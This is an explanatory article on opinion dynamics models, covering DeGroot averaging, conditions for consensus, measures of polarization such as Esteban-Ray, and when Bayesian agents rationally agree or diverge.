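# Opinion dynamics with confirmation bias and the backfire effect, and how such models produce polarization

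## Agents, beliefs and influence in the averaging model

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another, and where this leads a group over time. The group may come to agree, stay divided over many positions, or split into two distant camps. The last outcome is usually called polarization, though exact measures of it differ. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists study the subject mostly with mathematical models, in which each agent (a simulated person) holds a belief, represented by a number, and revises it after hearing from others.

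Two ideas from psychology have shaped models of polarization. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to views and evidence that fit one's existing beliefs. The backfire effect is the claim that people hold a belief more strongly after someone contradicts it. Modellers usually add these ideas by changing an older, simpler rule in which agents average their own beliefs with those of others.

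### Beliefs, arrows and time steps

An agent's belief is usually a number from 0 to 1. Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, use the statement "vaccines are safe" as an example. An agent at 0 is certain that it is false, and an agent at 1 is certain that it is true. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, list other scales, from a plain yes or no to the 0-to-10 scale on which the European Social Survey asks respondents how far European unification should go. An agent at 0.5 may be undecided or firmly convinced of a middle position, and the models do not distinguish between the two.

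The agents are the nodes of an influence graph. An arrow from B to A means that B influences A, and the arrow's weight gives the strength of that influence. Influence can go one way, as when a columnist sways thousands of readers but is not influenced by any of them.

*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) distinguishes synchronous models, in which all agents revise their beliefs at each time step, from asynchronous ones, in which only some do. The standard averaging model is synchronous.

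The last part of the model is the response function, which determines how far and in which direction an agent's belief moves for a given gap between that belief and another agent's. Modellers disagree mostly about this function.

### The averaging rule

The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the averaging rule its general form in 1974. Each agent's next belief is a weighted average of current beliefs, its own included. Write $x_i(t)$ for the belief of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. No weight is negative, and the weights that any one agent gives add up to 1. Then

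$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Because the weights add up to 1, the same rule can take the form of a movement:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr).$$

The second version shows the response function. For each influencer, the agent moves toward the influencer's view by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. With a weight of 0.3, a gap of 0.2 produces a shift of 0.06, and a gap of 0.8 produces a shift of 0.24. Even very distant views therefore influence the agent, and at equal weight the most distant view has the largest effect. This assumption may be unrealistic, and models of confirmation bias and backfire change it.

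Alvim and colleagues use a slightly different form of the rule, which they call the classical update. Each influence is a separate number between 0 and 1, and the influences on one agent need not add up to a fixed total. Every agent has an influence of 1 on itself. To update, an agent multiplies the gap between its belief and each other agent's belief by that agent's influence on it, adds up the results, and divides by the number of agents that influence it, including itself. Suppose two others influence an agent, with strengths 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by three gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.1 in DeGroot's sense, and the agent keeps 0.7 for its own belief. Because of this division, every agent always keeps some weight on its own belief.

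A group of three shows the rule at work. The weights come from an example in Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*. Agents A and C never hear each other, but both exchange views with B. A gives half its weight to itself and half to B, C does likewise, and B gives a third to each of the three. Let A start at 0.2, B at 0.9 and C at 0.1. After one step A is at (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55, B at (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and C at (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Further steps give:

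| Step | A | B | C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.5500 | 0.4000 | 0.5000 | 0.1500 |
| 2 | 0.4750 | 0.4833 | 0.4500 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.4792 | 0.4694 | 0.4667 | 0.0125 |
| Limit | 0.4714 | 0.4714 | 0.4714 | 0 |

The group ends above the plain average of its starting beliefs, 0.4, because B, who starts high, has two listeners while A and C have one each. The averaging rule never changes the sum of twice A's belief, three times B's and twice C's, which is 3.3 at the start. Once all three hold the same belief, seven times that belief must equal 3.3, so the limit is 3.3/7, or about 0.4714. The starting beliefs of A, B and C therefore have weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 in the outcome. Proskurnikov and Tempo call these weights the agents' social power.

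### Strong connection and source components

In the example, every agent influences every other, either directly or through a chain, as A influences C through B. A graph with this property is called strongly connected. Many graphs are not strongly connected, and in those the outcome depends on which agents influence which others, directly or indirectly.

The mathematician Frank Harary described an example with six members in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). A and B influence each other. C, D and E form a second strongly connected group, and neither group influences the other. Both groups influence F, who influences nobody. The pair and the trio are source components, meaning strongly connected groups that nobody outside influences (Harary's term was "power subgroup"). F is not a source component because others influence F.

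If the pair settles on 0.2 and the trio on 0.8, and F divides its weight equally among itself, one member of the pair and one of the trio, then F ends at 0.5 wherever it started. Adding an arrow from F to A lets the trio's views reach A and B through F, so the pair is no longer a source component. The trio is then the only source component, and all six agents end at 0.8.

If every agent gives some weight to its own view, averaging brings the group to consensus from every starting point if and only if the graph has exactly one source component. A strongly connected graph always meets this condition because the whole group forms a single source component.

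### Why averaging ends in consensus

An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it or lower than the lowest. So the highest belief in the group can never rise, and the lowest can never fall. In the table, the highest belief goes from 0.9 to 0.55, 0.4833 and 0.4792, while the lowest goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.4667. An individual agent's belief can still change direction. B's belief drops to 0.4, rises and then falls slightly, and the highest belief alternates between B and A.

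The highest and lowest beliefs could still converge to different values, so this does not yet prove consensus. To rule that out, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest beliefs at some step, $n$ the number of agents, and $w$ the smallest positive weight in the graph, including self-weights.

The agent at $m$ puts at least $w$ on its own belief, and nothing else in its average exceeds $M$. One step later it therefore stands no higher than $M-w(M-m)$. The same limit applies to every agent it directly influences, since they too put at least $w$ on the belief $m$. After a second step the limit is $M-w^2(M-m)$, and it now covers the agents whom those agents influence as well. The pull of the lowest belief spreads along the arrows in this way, weaker at each stage but never zero. In a strongly connected graph no agent is more than $n-1$ arrows away from any other. After $n-1$ steps, then, nobody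 stands higher than

$$M-w^{\,n-1}(M-m).$$

The lowest belief has not fallen in the meantime, so the distance between the highest and lowest beliefs has shrunk by at least the fraction $w^{\,n-1}$. It shrinks by at least that fraction again in every later round of $n-1$ steps, and therefore converges to zero.

For the group of three, $w$ is 1/3 and $n$ is 3, so the argument guarantees a reduction of at least one ninth every two steps. The actual reduction over the first two steps is from 0.8 to 0.033. In a large network, the guaranteed fraction is too small to predict the speed, and two groups with only a weak link between them may stay apart for a long time before they merge.

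The condition that agents keep some weight on their own view also matters, because without it beliefs can cycle forever. If two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8 and each puts all its weight on the other, they swap beliefs at every step. The highest belief never falls, even though the graph is strongly connected. In a strongly connected graph, one agent with some weight on its own view is enough to prevent such a cycle.

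Consensus also tends to survive small changes that make the model more realistic. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) gives conditions under which agents reach consensus even though the weights change from step to step. Every positive weight, including self-weights, must stay above some fixed minimum. Within every period of a certain number of steps, the arrows taken together must also allow at least one agent to reach all the others. Under these conditions, people who meet only occasionally and whose trust in each other varies from week to week would still end up agreeing.

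### From social power to Abelson's puzzle

In 1956 the social psychologist John French wanted to measure power within groups. In his theory, another person's opinion exerts a force on a person's own opinion, in proportion to the other's power and the gap between their opinions. The person's existing opinion exerts an opposing force. The person moves to the point where the forces cancel, which is a weighted average of the opinions involved. French worked mainly with equal weights and stated conditions for agreement without proving them.

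Harary corrected and proved these conditions. The 1959 chapter in Cartwright's collection contains the theorem that a strongly connected group always reaches a common opinion. It also contains a less comforting one: where a group has a single source component, the starting opinions of everyone outside it have no effect at all on the final opinion. For DeGroot, fifteen years later, consensus was the purpose of the exercise. DeGroot wanted a simple procedure by which a panel of experts could merge their separate probability estimates into one. (Whether a rational expert should merge estimates in this way is another question.)

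Robert Abelson saw the result as a problem. In 1964 he studied a continuous-time version of the model, in which each belief moves toward the others at a rate proportional to the gaps between them. This version also led to consensus, under essentially the same condition on the graph. Abelson then let the strength of influence between two people depend on their beliefs, and argued that consensus would still follow. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, that claim is too strong as Abelson stated it, but it holds if influence varies continuously with the beliefs and never drops to zero. Under those conditions, weakening the influence between people who disagree is not enough to prevent consensus.

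Yet Abelson knew of studies of American communities in which opinion had settled into two opposed blocs. He asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" (opinions clustered at two separate points on the scale). This has come to be known as Abelson's puzzle, the question of why lasting disagreement is so common if influence pulls people together.

Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) point out in *Models of Social Influence* that the averaging model is partly right. Many groups agree on a great many things, which observers overlook because nobody argues about them any more. There is also plenty of experimental evidence that people shift toward the views of those they talk to. But disagreement persists, and in some cases grows, in studies of student dormitories, work teams and national opinion surveys.

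Growing disagreement is harder to explain than persistent disagreement. Modellers can produce persistent disagreement fairly easily by assuming that agents remain partly attached to their starting beliefs. But as Flache and colleagues note, an averaging agent can never move outside the range of the group's initial beliefs, so a group of moderates cannot split into two groups of extremists. Later modellers have looked for the missing assumption in how people discount views far from their own, how they move away from views they reject, and how the shape of the graph may prevent some of them from influencing one another.

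## What polarization means and how it is measured

Abelson wanted a model that ends in two opposed blocs. Other researchers use "polarization" for other outcomes, and a model can produce one outcome without the others. Two common measures of polarization can also rank the same pair of populations in opposite order.

### Four uses of the word

In its loosest sense, polarization means any lack of consensus, and Alvim and colleagues point out that many modellers use the term this way. By that standard, a group with a thousand agents at 0.5 and one at 0.6 is polarized. "Lasting disagreement" is a better name for this outcome.

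Polarization can also mean wide spread, where beliefs lie far from one another or from their average. A population whose beliefs are spaced evenly from 0 to 1 has a wide spread but no camps.

Abelson's blocs are a narrower case, in which beliefs form two sizeable groups that are far apart, and the members of each group think alike. The word polarization is clearest when kept for this outcome. When more than two camps form, modellers often call the result fragmentation.

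Psychologists use "group polarization" in a different sense, to mean a group's shift toward a more extreme version of its initial leaning. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, studied groups that advised on risky choices, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company. The groups tended to recommend more risk than their members had recommended individually. Later experimenters found a shift toward caution where the members had initially leaned that way. Some mock juries settled on damages higher or lower than any juror had favoured before the discussion. The averaging rule cannot take a group outside its initial range.

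A jury of this kind has nevertheless reached agreement. If three jurors at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all move to 0.9, their average distance from the midpoint doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while the spread of their beliefs falls to zero. Starnini and colleagues therefore treat group polarization as a form of extremeness and distinguish it from polarization proper. But group polarization would drive two groups further apart if they leaned in opposite directions and the members of each talked only to one another.

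Political scientists also use "polarization" for two things that a model with one belief per agent does not represent: hostility between supporters of different parties, and correlation between people's opinions on separate issues.

### The Esteban-Ray measure

The economists Joan-María Esteban and Debraj Ray published the best-known measure of opposed camps in 1994. They were thinking of incomes, and of a society whose middle class disappears into the rich and the poor. The same formula works for beliefs. Suppose that a fraction $\pi_i$ of the population holds belief $y_i$. Then polarization is

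$$P=K\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i^{1+\alpha}\,\pi_j\,|y_i-y_j|.$$

In the formula, a person in group $i$ feels alienated from each member of group $j$ in proportion to the distance $|y_i-y_j|$ between their beliefs. The antagonism is stronger when more people share the person's position, so the distance is multiplied by $\pi_i^{\alpha}$, which Esteban and Ray call identification. The remaining factors, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, are the fractions of the population in groups $i$ and $j$. The double sum adds up the antagonism over all pairs of groups, and the constant $K$ only sets the units.

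Likeness within camps and distance between them therefore both raise the score, and $\alpha$ sets how much likeness counts. At $\alpha=0$, identification has no effect, and the score is $K$ times the average gap between two people picked at random, which is close to the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

Esteban and Ray justified the formula with four axioms. One of them, Condition H, requires that if one society is more polarized than another, it remains so when both populations grow by the same factor. The other three describe changes that should raise polarization in a population of three groups.

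- **Axiom 1.** A large group faces two small ones of equal size, which lie close together. The two small groups merge at the point midway between them.
- **Axiom 2.** A middle group lies between a large group and a smaller one, and nearer to the smaller. It moves nearer still.
- **Axiom 3.** Two equal groups hold the ends and a third sits exactly halfway between them. People leave the middle in equal numbers for both ends.

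Merging two small groups shows how polarization differs from spread. Suppose 60% of a population is at 0.1, 20% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.9, and the two smaller groups merge at 0.8. With $\alpha=1.6$ and $K=1{,}000$, the Esteban-Ray score rises from 88 to 113, while the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, falls slightly from 0.122 to 0.118.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, derived what each axiom requires of the formula. Condition H holds only if antagonism is a power of group size multiplied by some function of distance. Given that form, Axiom 1 holds exactly when $\alpha$ is above zero. Axiom 2 holds exactly when each further unit of distance adds at least as much alienation as the last. Axiom 3 depends on both $\alpha$ and the alienation function, but it holds for every alienation function that satisfies Axiom 2 as long as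 $\alpha$ is no higher than about 1.6.

The axioms support the formula less firmly than Esteban and Ray believed. They claimed that only their family of measures satisfied all the axioms, but *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures* (Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada, 2018) gave a counterexample and repaired the theorem by strengthening Axiom 1. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol then showed that the result also depends on treating people as infinitely divisible, so that a group can be arbitrarily small. If groups consist of whole people, many other formulas satisfy the axioms, including one that squares the distance.

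Axiom 2 may also not describe people accurately. There is some evidence that alienation levels off at large distances, so that someone at 0 finds a view at 0.9 hardly more alien than one at 0.8. A researcher who accepts that evidence can drop Axiom 2 and keep the others.

### A worked example with five bins

Hardly any two agents in a simulation hold exactly the same belief, so Alvim and colleagues divide the scale into bins and treat every agent in a bin as holding the belief at its midpoint. They use five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", with $\alpha=1.6$ and $K=1{,}000$. That value of $\alpha$ is at the top of the range that the axioms allow, so the measure gives similarity within camps about as much weight as it can.

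The midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If half the agents are in each outer bin, the distance between the camps is 0.8, and each camp contributes

$$1{,}000\times 0.5^{2.6}\times 0.5\times 0.8\approx 66,$$

which makes 132 in total. If the camps occupy the second and fourth bins instead, the distance is 0.4 and the total is 66. For an even spread, every group has a share of 0.2, and the distances over all ordered pairs of bins add up to 8. The score is then $1{,}000\times 0.2^{3.6}\times 8$, or about 24.

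| Distribution over the five bins | Esteban-Ray, α = 1.6 | Esteban-Ray, α = 0 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each outer bin | 132 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Half in the second, half in the fourth | 66 | 200 | 0.04 |
| One fifth in each bin | 24 | 320 | 0.08 |
| Three quarters in the middle, one eighth in each outer bin | 51 | 175 | 0.04 |

Both measures rank the split between the outer bins highest, but they order the next two rows differently. The even spread has twice the variance of the milder split because two fifths of its members are at the ends of the scale, but its Esteban-Ray score is much lower because no camp is large. If $\alpha$ were below about 0.51, the Esteban-Ray measure would also rank the even spread above the milder split.

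Both measures can be misleading for the last row. A large moderate majority with two small fringes has the same variance as two moderate camps of equal size. The Esteban-Ray measure gives these cases different scores, but it scores the moderate majority twice as high as the even spread. Most of that score comes from the majority's distance from the fringes, multiplied by the strong identification within the majority. So a fairly high Esteban-Ray score doesn't prove that a population has split into two camps.

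Starnini and colleagues report general agreement that polarization is lowest when everyone agrees and highest when two equal camps occupy the ends of the scale, but no agreed order for the cases in between. They suggest the even spread of opinions as a dividing line between consensus and polarization, and use the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) as the measure, scaled so that its maximum is 1. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, an even spread then scores 0.577. Two equal camps at 0.3 and 0.7 score only 0.4 and so fall on the side of consensus, which is hard to accept if polarization means opposed camps.

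### Problems at the borders of bins

Bins solve a problem with the measure, which otherwise treats people with slightly different opinions as separate groups that do not identify with each other at all. For example, without bins, and with the same $\alpha$ and $K$ as before, three equal groups at 0, 0.5 and 1 score 77. If half of the middle group moves to 0.05 and the other half to 0.95, the score falls to 67, even though everyone is now in one of two tight clusters at the ends. If those who moved then go the last 0.05 to 0 and 1, the score rises to 165.

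Crespo and Raventós-Pujol found this kind of reversal in a similar example for every $\alpha$ from 0.3 upward. They propose squaring the distance, which restores the expected order in that example for every $\alpha$ the axioms allow. Using five bins also restores the expected order here, with scores of 61 before the move and 132 after it.

But binning can produce a high score even when agents nearly agree. If half the agents approach 0.4, a border between bins, from below and half from above, they stay in different bins, whose midpoints are 0.2 apart, even when their beliefs differ by only 0.002. The score stays at 33 however close the beliefs come, which is higher than for an even spread over the whole scale. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, six agents start at equal intervals from 0 to 1, and all their beliefs converge to 0.5. With two bins, the score never goes to zero, because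 0.5 is the border between them. It does with three bins, because 0.5 is then in the middle of one. Their theorem that polarization vanishes when beliefs converge therefore excludes convergence to a border.

They defend the jump by arguing that a border can mark a decision. If one parent's confidence in a vaccine is just below 0.5 and another's is just above, only the second may have their child vaccinated. This defence is fair where the border marks a decision, but it is much weaker for the border between "fairly against" and "neutral", where no particular action changes.

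Bin borders also distort the score when the population is not near consensus. Two equal camps at 0.19 and 0.81 score 132, while camps at 0.21 and 0.79 score 66, although the gap between them has shrunk only from 0.62 to 0.58. Camps at 0.21 and 0.39 score zero because they share a bin. The variance of the original beliefs has no such jumps, so it is a useful check on any sudden change in a binned score.

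### Other measures of a distribution

Researchers have proposed many alternative measures. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation study of political beliefs in European countries, adopts a list of nine from earlier work by Bramson and colleagues. One is coverage, the fraction of intervals on the opinion scale that contain at least one person. Coverage distinguishes two camps from an even spread of opinions, but it does not depend on how far apart the camps are.

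One way to detect two camps is to test whether the distribution of opinions has two peaks. A common test is the bimodality coefficient, computed from the distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) compared several measures on artificial data and found that this coefficient often classifies a lopsided distribution with a single peak as strongly bimodal. Opinion on vaccines may well have that shape, with a large majority on one side and a thin tail on the other.

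*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) proposes an alternative that defines polarization by how much effort it would take to bring a whole distribution of opinions into agreement. The measure calculates the point of agreement rather than fixing it in advance. The paper tests the measure against the judgment of sixty polarization researchers, who had rated fifteen invented distributions for an earlier study. With suitable parameters, the measure's ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.89 with the researchers' ranking, where 1 means identical order. If there are no ties, the two rankings order about 6 of the 105 possible pairs differently.

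The best version of the Esteban-Ray measure did as well as the new measure, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Both did better than measures based on dispersion, which suggests that researchers in the field mean more than spread by polarization. The new measure is faster to compute on fine scales. Like the others, it depends only on how many people hold each belief, so it contains no information about who is connected to whom.

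### Disagreement along ties

To include the network, modellers add up the squared gaps between connected agents:

$$D=\sum_{(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

where the sum covers every pair joined by a tie. Suppose two friends are at 0.2, two others are at 0.8, and one tie joins the pairs. Then $D$ is $0.6^2=0.36$. If that tie breaks, $D$ falls to zero. No belief has changed, and the variance is still 0.09.

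Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023), in *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*, found this effect on a larger scale. In their model, ties between agents who disagree are more likely to break, and new ties form between friends of friends. They usually protect about 5% of ties from breaking, to represent family members and colleagues whom people don't drop over an argument. Without protected ties, the network tends to splinter into clusters of like-minded agents. The variance of beliefs is then at its highest and disagreement along ties at its lowest, so low disagreement between neighbours could be mistaken for harmony.

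*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates people with language models, therefore reports the dispersion of opinion separately from its segregation along ties. Its measures of segregation include the share of replies between agents on opposite sides. In its simulations, too, dispersion and segregation sometimes moved in opposite directions. Segregation is also hard to interpret by itself when opinions barely differ, because almost every tie then joins people in the same camp, whatever the shape of the network.

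## What rational updating requires and when rational agents diverge

Averaging opinions is rational only under narrow conditions, and rational people can even move apart after hearing the same thing. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't always point to a bias or a gap in the network. Many modellers nonetheless treat averaging as the normal case and confirmation bias as a departure from it. Alvim and colleagues call averaging "classical" and write that their agents "present some Bayesian reasoning", since each agent corrects its belief in light of new evidence, namely other agents' opinions.

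### Bayes' rule

The usual standard for rational updating is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $D$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before the evidence, which come from the person's prior belief. The fraction on the left is the odds afterwards, which give the posterior belief. The likelihood ratio between them measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio above 1 raises the belief, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

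Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false moves the odds to 4 to 1, a belief of 0.8. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves them to 16 to 1, a belief of about 0.94.

Suppose that two people start at 0.5 and each finds one of these two pieces of evidence, so both are at 0.8 when they meet. Averaging their opinions would keep them at 0.8, but under Bayes' rule both should move to 0.94 if each knows that the other's evidence is independent and equally strong. Rational agents can therefore move outside the range of their group's opinions, which averaging agents never do. The mock jurors who settled on damages higher than any of them had favoured may have been pooling separate reasons in this way, though other explanations are possible.

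Averaging follows from Bayes' rule in some cases. Suppose several people are estimating a quantity, such as a temperature, and each has taken one measurement. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance, and nobody knew anything about the temperature beforehand, then the best estimate after these people first exchange their estimates is the plain average.

### Counting the same evidence twice

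In the earlier group, A and C both talk to B but never to each other. If their starting numbers, 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, are measurements of this kind, the first exchange moves A to 0.55, the average of A's and B's measurements, and B to 0.4, the average of all three. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, and the trouble starts with the second exchange.

At the next step A hears 0.4 from B. If A knows who talks to whom, A can work out that B's figure is an average of three measurements, two of which A has already used, so the third must be 0.1. A and C, by the same reasoning, then both move to 0.4, and all three stay there.

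If A instead averages its old belief of 0.55 with B's belief of 0.4, it arrives at 0.475. This counts A's and B's measurements twice, once through each belief, so each has a weight of 5/12 while C's has only 1/6. More rounds of averaging bring the group to agreement at about 0.471, well above the 0.4 that the evidence supports.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. They show that it makes a person's influence on the group depend on connections as well as accuracy. B's measurement is no more accurate than the others, yet it ends with the largest weight. On a real network, someone may hear the same rumour from six friends who all heard it from one person, and an averaging agent treats it as six independent opinions.

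A's correction is easy with three people but nearly impossible with three thousand, because it requires knowing the network's structure and doing a lot of algebra. Averaging may therefore describe people better than Bayes' rule does, and Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri found that it did in an experiment with 665 people in 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The averaging rule can fairly be called "classical", but it is rational only for a first exchange of independent estimates.

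### When rational people must agree

A different argument might still support the idea that rational people end in consensus. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge between them, even if they have quite different information and neither reveals it.

The theorem explicitly assumes a common prior and common knowledge of posteriors. A common prior means that both people would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both update by Bayes' rule on true information, and that this too is common knowledge.

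In the proof, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two people's posteriors for the event. Given only what is common knowledge between them, the first person might have received various pieces of private information, but each must lead to $q_1$, or else $q_1$ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given the common knowledge alone is an average over these possibilities, so it also equals $q_1$. The same reasoning for the second person shows that it equals $q_2$. Because the two share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so $q_1=q_2$.

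Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In a card-game version of Aumann's counterexample, a dealer randomly draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann gives the claim probability 1/2, and Ben, who can rule out only the 4, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But these probabilities are not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the card may be the 3, and in that case Ann would not know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

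Ben now announces "one third". If the card were the 3, this would tell Ann that it was not the 4, and she would drop to zero. Ann instead repeats "one half", so Ben concludes that the card is not the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. They reach agreement through Ben's inference from Ann's unchanged estimate, rather than by averaging their estimates.

Conversations on a social network rarely look like this. Few people state probabilities, and a reader of a post often can't tell who else has read it or whether its author means it. An opinion also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. After a single toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. It is also 2/3 after three heads and a tail, so someone who hears only "two thirds" can't tell which tosses the other person saw. With a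 common prior and full trust, repeated announcements would still lead to equal posteriors, but only if both people kept drawing the right inferences from each other's replies.

The common prior is more controversial. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to Aumann in conversation that people may make one such error by disregarding information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

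The theorem also gives little support to averaging opinions as a way to reach consensus. Agents who repeatedly average their opinions on a strongly connected graph come to agree whether or not they have any evidence to exchange. Discussing the literature that includes DeGroot's paper, Aumann remarks that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors simply differ.

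### Opposite conclusions from the same words

Two Bayesian agents who start with the same belief about a claim can diverge if they trust its source differently. Suppose two listeners each give a claim a probability of 50%, and then a source asserts it. The source is either honest and tells the truth 80% of the time, or inverts the truth and tells it only 20% of the time. One listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the source is honest, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance.

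If the claim is true, the trusting listener expects the source to assert it with probability

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

If the claim is false, the corresponding figure is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 to 0.26, and the listener's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.74. For the distrustful listener the two figures are swapped, and the belief falls to 0.26, even though both listeners have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

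The result depends on what the listeners think a dishonest source does. Suppose a dishonest source asserts the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true, instead of inverting the truth. The table gives the listener's belief after the assertion in each case, starting from 0.5.

| Probability that the source is honest | Otherwise it inverts the truth | Otherwise it speaks at random |
|---|---|---|
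| 90% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A rational agent who suspects that a source's reports are random responds to them less, and ignores them if certain they are random, but never moves in the opposite direction. This kind of distrust can therefore justify discounting other people's views. Moving away from a view is rational only if the agent believes the source is systematically wrong, so that its claims are evidence against what it asserts.

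People often have reason to think a source is careless or partisan, but that is different from thinking it tends to say the opposite of the truth. If a press officer would call a product safe whether or not it is, the statement gives no information, and a listener should ignore it. The statement is evidence against the product only if the listener thinks the company is more likely to make such statements when the product is unsafe.

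A listener who thinks a source inverts the truth must also become more confident in a claim when the source denies it. A denial should therefore have raised the distrustful listener's belief to 0.74. Someone whose belief grows stronger no matter what an opponent says is not following Bayes' rule. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of a gambler who grows more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green.

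A listener can also have reason to distrust a source whose opinion is far from their own. For example, a listener might think a source is equally likely to be honest or to speak at random. If the listener gives a claim a probability of 0.5, hearing the source assert it does not change the listener's estimate of the source's honesty. If the listener gives the claim a probability of 0.1, an honest source would assert it with probability 0.26 and a random one with probability 0.5, so the probability that the source is honest falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. The listener then has grounds for giving less weight to what the source says next. This offers some justification for discounting the distant views of strangers, although how much depends on what the listener already knew about the speaker.

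Jern and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which the same evidence can move two Bayesians in opposite directions, assuming that the two agree on how the evidence arises and differ only in their prior beliefs. In the simplest case, the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, so both people have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. This rules out both divergence and the case where a believer becomes less sure while a doubter becomes more sure, which many psychologists had accepted as rational. Opposite movements become possible when the two people's background beliefs also affect what the evidence means to them, as beliefs about the source's honesty do in the example above.

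Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and another finding that it does not. Each side became more convinced of its own view. Suppose that studies usually find the truth when expert opinion is correct, but are equally likely to come out either way when expert opinion is wrong, because researchers' own views influence their results. Conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong. In the numbers Jern and colleagues use, a given pair of opposite results has probability 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.09 if they are right. If both supporters and opponents think that most experts disagree with them, conflicting studies support each side's view. A supporter who puts the probability of deterrence at 0.8 should raise it to about 0.88, and an opponent who puts it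 at 0.2 should lower it to about 0.12.

Such cases need not be rare. When Jern and colleagues chose probabilities at random for the kinds of problem in which beliefs can move in opposite directions, the two simulated people diverged in roughly 5 to 12% of trials. Jern and colleagues conclude only that the results of the 1979 study do not rule out this kind of reasoning, not that its participants reasoned this way.

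To gain more control over what people assumed, they asked 417 online participants to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had. Each class contained two diseases, and a chart showed how common each was. Participants then saw two test results that could not both be correct. In one condition, the first result named the most common disease of all and the second named a rare disease of the opposite class. A Bayesian should dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more certain. In a control condition, the results named only the two classes, so a Bayesian should not change their judgment.

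Among participants who were also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. When participants were not asked this, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain. The results support the prediction about direction, but many participants did not behave as predicted.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people and measured how far beliefs moved as well as in which direction. Again, more people became more certain than in the control condition (45% against 31%). But the average change was indistinguishable from the control group's, whereas an ideal Bayesian's belief would have risen from 0.65 to 0.83. In this task, at least, people therefore diverged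 less than they rationally should have. A model in which people consider only two hypotheses at a time fitted their answers best.

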